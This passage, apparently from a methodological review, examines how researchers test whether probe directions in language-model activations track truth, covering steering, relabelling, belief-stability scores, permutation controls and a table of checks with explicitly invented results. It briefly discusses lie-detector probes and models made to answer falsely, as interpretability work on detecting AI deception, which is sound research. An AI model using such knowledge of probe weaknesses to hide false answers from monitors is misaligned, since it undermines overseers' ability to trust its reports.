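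A direction should be selective within a text as well as between statements. In one example, a difference-of-means probe correctly classified a statement as false at its full stop, but gave a 0.95 probability of "true" at the question mark that ended the text. Someone who didn't know where the claim ended would have used the wrong classification.

They test manipulation and locality together. They stop a sentence just before its claim, as in "The city of Riga is in", and push the activation there toward "true" and, separately, toward "false". They then record how each push changes the log-probability of the correct ending, "Latvia", and of random tokens of the same length. The effect specific to the correct ending is

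(*C*₊ − *C*₋) − (*R*₊ − *R*₋),

where *C* is the change for the correct ending, *R* is the change for the random tokens, and the signs show the direction of the push. For example, if the correct ending changes by +0.5 and −0.3 and the random tokens by +0.2 and −0.1, the specific effect is 0.8 − 0.3 = 0.5.

They divide this effect by the spread it leaves unexplained and take the absolute value. Across 48 model-dataset combinations, the result was 0.44 for their "true" direction, 0.41 for a direction fitted by Bürger and colleagues' method, and 0.16 for the difference of means. Bürger and colleagues' method classified and transferred less well in the same tests, so a direction can do well on manipulation and badly on generalisation.

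Random tokens are a weak control because a direction that made every country's name more likely would pass, whether or not it favoured the right country. A plausible wrong ending such as "Estonia" would be a stricter one. Taking the absolute value also hides the sign, so a push toward "true" could score the same whether it made the correct ending more or less likely.

### Changing the labels of statements that are neither

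*Epistemic Familiarity is Associated With Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (Dies, Maynard and colleagues, 2025) tests how much a probe's classifications depend on the labels given to statements that are neither true nor false. Some statements use invented names, such as "The city of Norminsk is located in Jamoates." Others come from fiction, such as "The city of Bikini Bottom is located in the Pacific Ocean."

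One check starts with a probe fitted to separate true statements from all others. One group of the other statements, such as those with invented names, is then relabeled as true, and the probe is refitted and applied to held-out true statements. A retraction is a held-out true statement that the old probe classified as true but the new one does not, because the boundary has moved. If the old probe classified 950 true statements as true and the new one classifies 19 of them as not true, the retraction rate is 2%.

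Across 21 models, the median retraction rates were below 2% for city locations, 4% for the uses of medicines and 8% for word meanings. Relabelling the invented statements often caused at least as many retractions as relabelling the fictional ones, but the differences were small. The effects were much larger when the researchers put 100 of the relabelled statements in a prompt before asking whether a true statement was correct. For cities, the median retraction rate was then 51% to 53% with invented statements and 17% to 27% with fictional ones.

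Low rates for the probes are not very surprising. The held-out truths have the same activations before and after the relabelling, and similar statements in the fitting data keep the label "true", so little in that data would make the new probe reject them. In the prompt version, the added text also changes the model's activations, so the two sets of rates aren't directly comparable. The probe test can detect a direction that depends on a particular choice of labels, but it can't distinguish truth from common opinion, because a direction that tracked common opinion could be just as stable.

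### A graded measure of stability

Herrmann and Levinstein left open whether a model's beliefs should also be stable as new information arrives. *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (Dies, Fitelson and Eliassi-Rad, 2026) adapts the philosopher Hannes Leitgeb's idea that a belief should stay probable given anything else the believer does not reject. If a model gives equal support to "Paris is in France" and "Oslo is in Norway", but also treats "Oslo is in Sweden" as plausible, its belief about Oslo is less stable than its belief about Paris.

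A three-label probe sorts statements into beliefs ("true"), disbeliefs ("false") and suspended beliefs ("neither"). The stability of a belief *P* is

*γ*(*P*) = (number of statements *x* for which Pr(*P* | *x*) > *t*) / (number of statements *x*),

where *x* ranges over every other statement that the probe doesn't label false, and *t* is the lowest "true" probability among the beliefs. To estimate Pr(*P* | *x*), the researchers give the model the sentence "Given *x*, *P*." and read its activations with a probe fitted on such sentences. If a belief stays above *t* for 88 of 100 other statements, its stability is 0.88.

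The researchers tested 12 models with 3 to 72 billion parameters. The median model had an average stability of 0.88 for city locations, 0.71 for medicines and 0.74 for word meanings. A belief's probability predicted less than half of the variation in its stability. They then paired beliefs that had similar probabilities but different stabilities, and challenged the model's judgement of each belief three times. In 30 of 36 combinations of model and topic, the model's support for its first judgement changed more, on average, for the less stable belief. But the 95% confidence interval for the difference was entirely above zero in only 11 of the 36, and in one it was entirely below zero. The association was also less consistent when they used a difference-of-means probe.

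The scores are hard to interpret, partly because a single weak belief sets the threshold *t*. With three labels, *t* can be as low as about one third, so a belief can count as surviving even when its "true" probability is below one half.

Doubt about *x* also lowers the estimate for *P*. In the logic that Dies, Fitelson and Eliassi-Rad use, "Given *x*, *P*" is neither true nor false when *x* is false. Suppose *P* has a probability of 0.9 and an unrelated *x* is false with probability 0.4. Learning *x* would leave the ordinary probability of *P* at 0.9, but "Given *x*, *P*" is true with a probability of only 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.54. If *t* is 0.6, the belief fails for that *x*. When they used an estimate that leaves out the "neither" cases, the scores clustered near 1. Much of the variation in stability may therefore come from doubt about the other statements. The two estimates still ranked beliefs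 similarly, with a positive correlation in every setting.

The study also measures how far the probabilities are from coherence. At most 0.21% of the pairs of statements satisfied the constraints exactly, but the median adjustment needed to satisfy them was only 0.015 to 0.062 per probability, depending on the topic. This quantifies "coherent enough", but the study has no human figure for comparison. Near-coherence also doesn't show that a probe detects anything, because a probe that gave all three labels a probability of one third for every sentence would satisfy the constraints exactly. Similarly, stability doesn't show that a judgement is correct, because, as the researchers point out, a wrong judgement that resisted all counterevidence would be highly stable.

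### Controls for chance and selection

Several easier controls test whether a direction's score could result from how researchers fitted and tested it. One is to keep both statements of a pair together in either the fitting data or the test data, as Vicidomini does. Suppose "The Sun is a star." is in the fitting data and "The Sun is a planet." is in the test data. A probe that had memorised topics would give the second statement the first one's label, which is always wrong, so its score could fall below chance. Splitting several wordings of one true statement between the two sets inflates the score, because the wordings share a label.

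A permutation test covers both luck and the choice of layer. Vicidomini's shuffled runs, which swap labels within pairs and repeat the layer search, give the value

*p* = (1 + number of shuffled runs that score at least as high as the real one) / (1 + number of shuffled runs).

The real AUROC on the 45 familiar pairs was 0.938. The 200 shuffled runs on those pairs averaged 0.588 and none reached 0.938, so *p* is 1/201, or about 0.005. How much selection adds to the AUROC depends on the data, so researchers need to repeat the test for each dataset. On 250 mixed pairs, for example, an AUROC of 0.638 was also significant at *p* = 0.005, although some shuffled runs on the 45 pairs had scored higher. Swapping labels also breaks their link with anything correlated with truth, so a direction that tracks word association would pass this test easily.

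Hewitt and Liang proposed a related control in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019). They give each word a fixed random label, fit a probe to those labels, and subtract its accuracy from that of a probe fit to the real task. They call the difference selectivity, a term Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad use differently. If the probes reach 95% accuracy on the real task and 60% on the random one, selectivity is 35 points.

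*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) interprets high selectivity as a sign that the activations encode the property in question. That interpretation is too strong when the property is truth, because a probe for common opinion would be just as selective. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects to the random task itself, because a word like "love" can be a noun or a verb in real language but has only one label in the control, where the best solution is to memorise the labels. For contrast pairs, researchers would also have to attach the random labels to something that recurs, such as the country at the end of each statement, because a probe can't learn the random label of a statement it never saw.

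### Controls for wording and interventions

Chance performance at the embedding layer is a weaker control. When both statements end in a full stop, the design guarantees this result, so the check can catch mistakes such as reading the wrong token but gives little evidence about what later layers compute. Vicidomini also compared separate directions for 33 categories of fact at this layer, found that all 528 cosines between them were exactly 1, and takes this to show that later layers create the differences between categories. But if the two statements in every pair have identical activations, their differences are all zero and define no direction, so the software may have returned the same default vector each time.

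The effect of intervening on a direction can be compared with the effect of the same intervention on random directions. After the layer where truth is easiest to read, the feed-forward part of each layer (the part that processes each token separately) tends to push activations against the truth direction. Vicidomini removed the component of this push along the truth direction. The AUROC in later layers rose in 17 of 18 tests, by an average of 0.014, whereas removing a random direction never changed it by more than 0.001.

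That comparison is not quite fair. Removing a random direction from a vector of 2,048 numbers removes only about 1/2,048 of its squared length on average, which is probably much less than removing the truth direction does. When researchers add vectors instead, they can give the random vector the same length as the truth vector, but it still mostly points in directions along which activations hardly vary. A difference of means for an unrelated property would be a stricter control.

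Sadiekh, Ericheva and Agarwal (2025), in *Polarity-Aware Probing for Quantifying Latent Alignment in Language Models*, test whether a CCS probe depends on the meaning of "not" by replacing the word with the meaningless marker "ttt". The sentence keeps its structure but loses the negation. One of their measures is a contradiction index for two opposed statements *A* and *B*,

*p*(*A*, yes) × *p*(*B*, yes) + *p*(*A*, no) × *p*(*B*, no),

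which is high when the probe accepts both statements or rejects both. If the two "yes" probabilities are 0.92 and 0.14 and each "no" probability is one minus the "yes", the index is 0.13 + 0.07 = 0.20. If they are 0.85 and 0.88, it is 0.77.

In the larger models, replacing "not" changed this index by an average of 0.32, compared with 0.07 for changing how the pairs were written. The probes therefore depended on the word "not" and not just on an extra token in that position. In some models the marker did not lower the scores, but this may only be because they were already low. In the small models, only 19% of layers reached 62.5% accuracy with ordinary sentences. The statements were harmful and harmless claims about groups of people, so the experiment did not test factual truth.

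The same swap would work well on factual statements. A direction that tracks association should give "Paris is not in France" and "Paris is ttt in France" similar scores, whereas one that tracks truth should score the first much lower.

### Matching the checks to the rival readings

Each alternative to truth that a direction might measure needs a test whose scores would differ depending on which of the two the direction measures. The table applies such tests to a hypothetical direction with an AUROC of 0.95 on held-out pairs about facts the model knows. All values in the last column are invented.

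| Rival reading | Check | If the direction tracks truth | If it tracks the rival | Imagined result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Luck or the choice of layer | Swap labels within pairs and repeat the layer search | Far above the shuffled scores | Within their range | 0.95, with no shuffled run above 0.67 |
| The last word itself | End both statements with a full stop and read there | Stays high | Falls toward 0.5 | 0.95 |
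| Recognition of the subject | Compare two statements about the same subject | High | About 0.5 | 0.95 |
| Word association | Test negated statements | High | Near 0 | 0.91 |
| Common opinion | Pair misconceptions with their corrections | High | Near 0 | 0.88 |
| What the model holds true | Test unknown facts, and facts the model consistently gets wrong | High on both | About 0.5 on unknown facts, near 0 on errors | 0.56 and 0.10 |
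| The model's answer | Keep the direction fixed and make the model answer falsely | High | Near 0 | 0.12 |

The last two results show that the imagined direction follows the model's answer. It passes the first five checks, so a researcher who ran only those might conclude that it tracks truth. Its high score on misconceptions is also consistent with following the answer, if the model answered those questions correctly. A researcher could have caught this earlier by using an output baseline, since a direction that only follows the answer should add little information beyond the answer probabilities.

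If the last result had been 0.90 instead of 0.12, the direction would not be following the answer, and the low scores on unknown facts and consistent errors would suggest that it tracks what the model believes. Separating belief from truth requires facts the model gets wrong, which some studies leave out. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, for example, the model's default belief is always true.

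It is also hard to use angles between directions to test whether a truth probe measures common opinion. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* compares falsehoods that people of a past era believed with falsehoods they did not, and finds that the direction separating them is almost perpendicular to its truth probe. This suggests the two directions measure different properties, but perpendicular directions can still give correlated scores. A more direct test would pair each old belief with its modern correction and check which one the truth probe ranks higher.

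No study has run all these checks on one fixed direction. Vicidomini combines splitting by pair, permutation tests, the embedding layer and random directions, but does not make models answer falsely or report results separately for known and unknown facts. Jayabahu tests fixed directions on models that answer falsely, but the prompt supplies the relevant fact or the information needed to infer it, so those experiments can't distinguish facts the model learned in training from facts it didn't. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad combine transfer, abstention and interventions, but they use invented names instead of real facts the model doesn't know, and they don't make models answer falsely.

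The most useful missing experiment would combine the last two checks in the table. Researchers would fix one direction and sort real facts into those the model knows, those it doesn't know and those it consistently gets wrong. They would use the direction to score all three groups twice, once while the model answers normally and once while it answers falsely. Steering with the same direction would then show whether the model uses what the direction measures.
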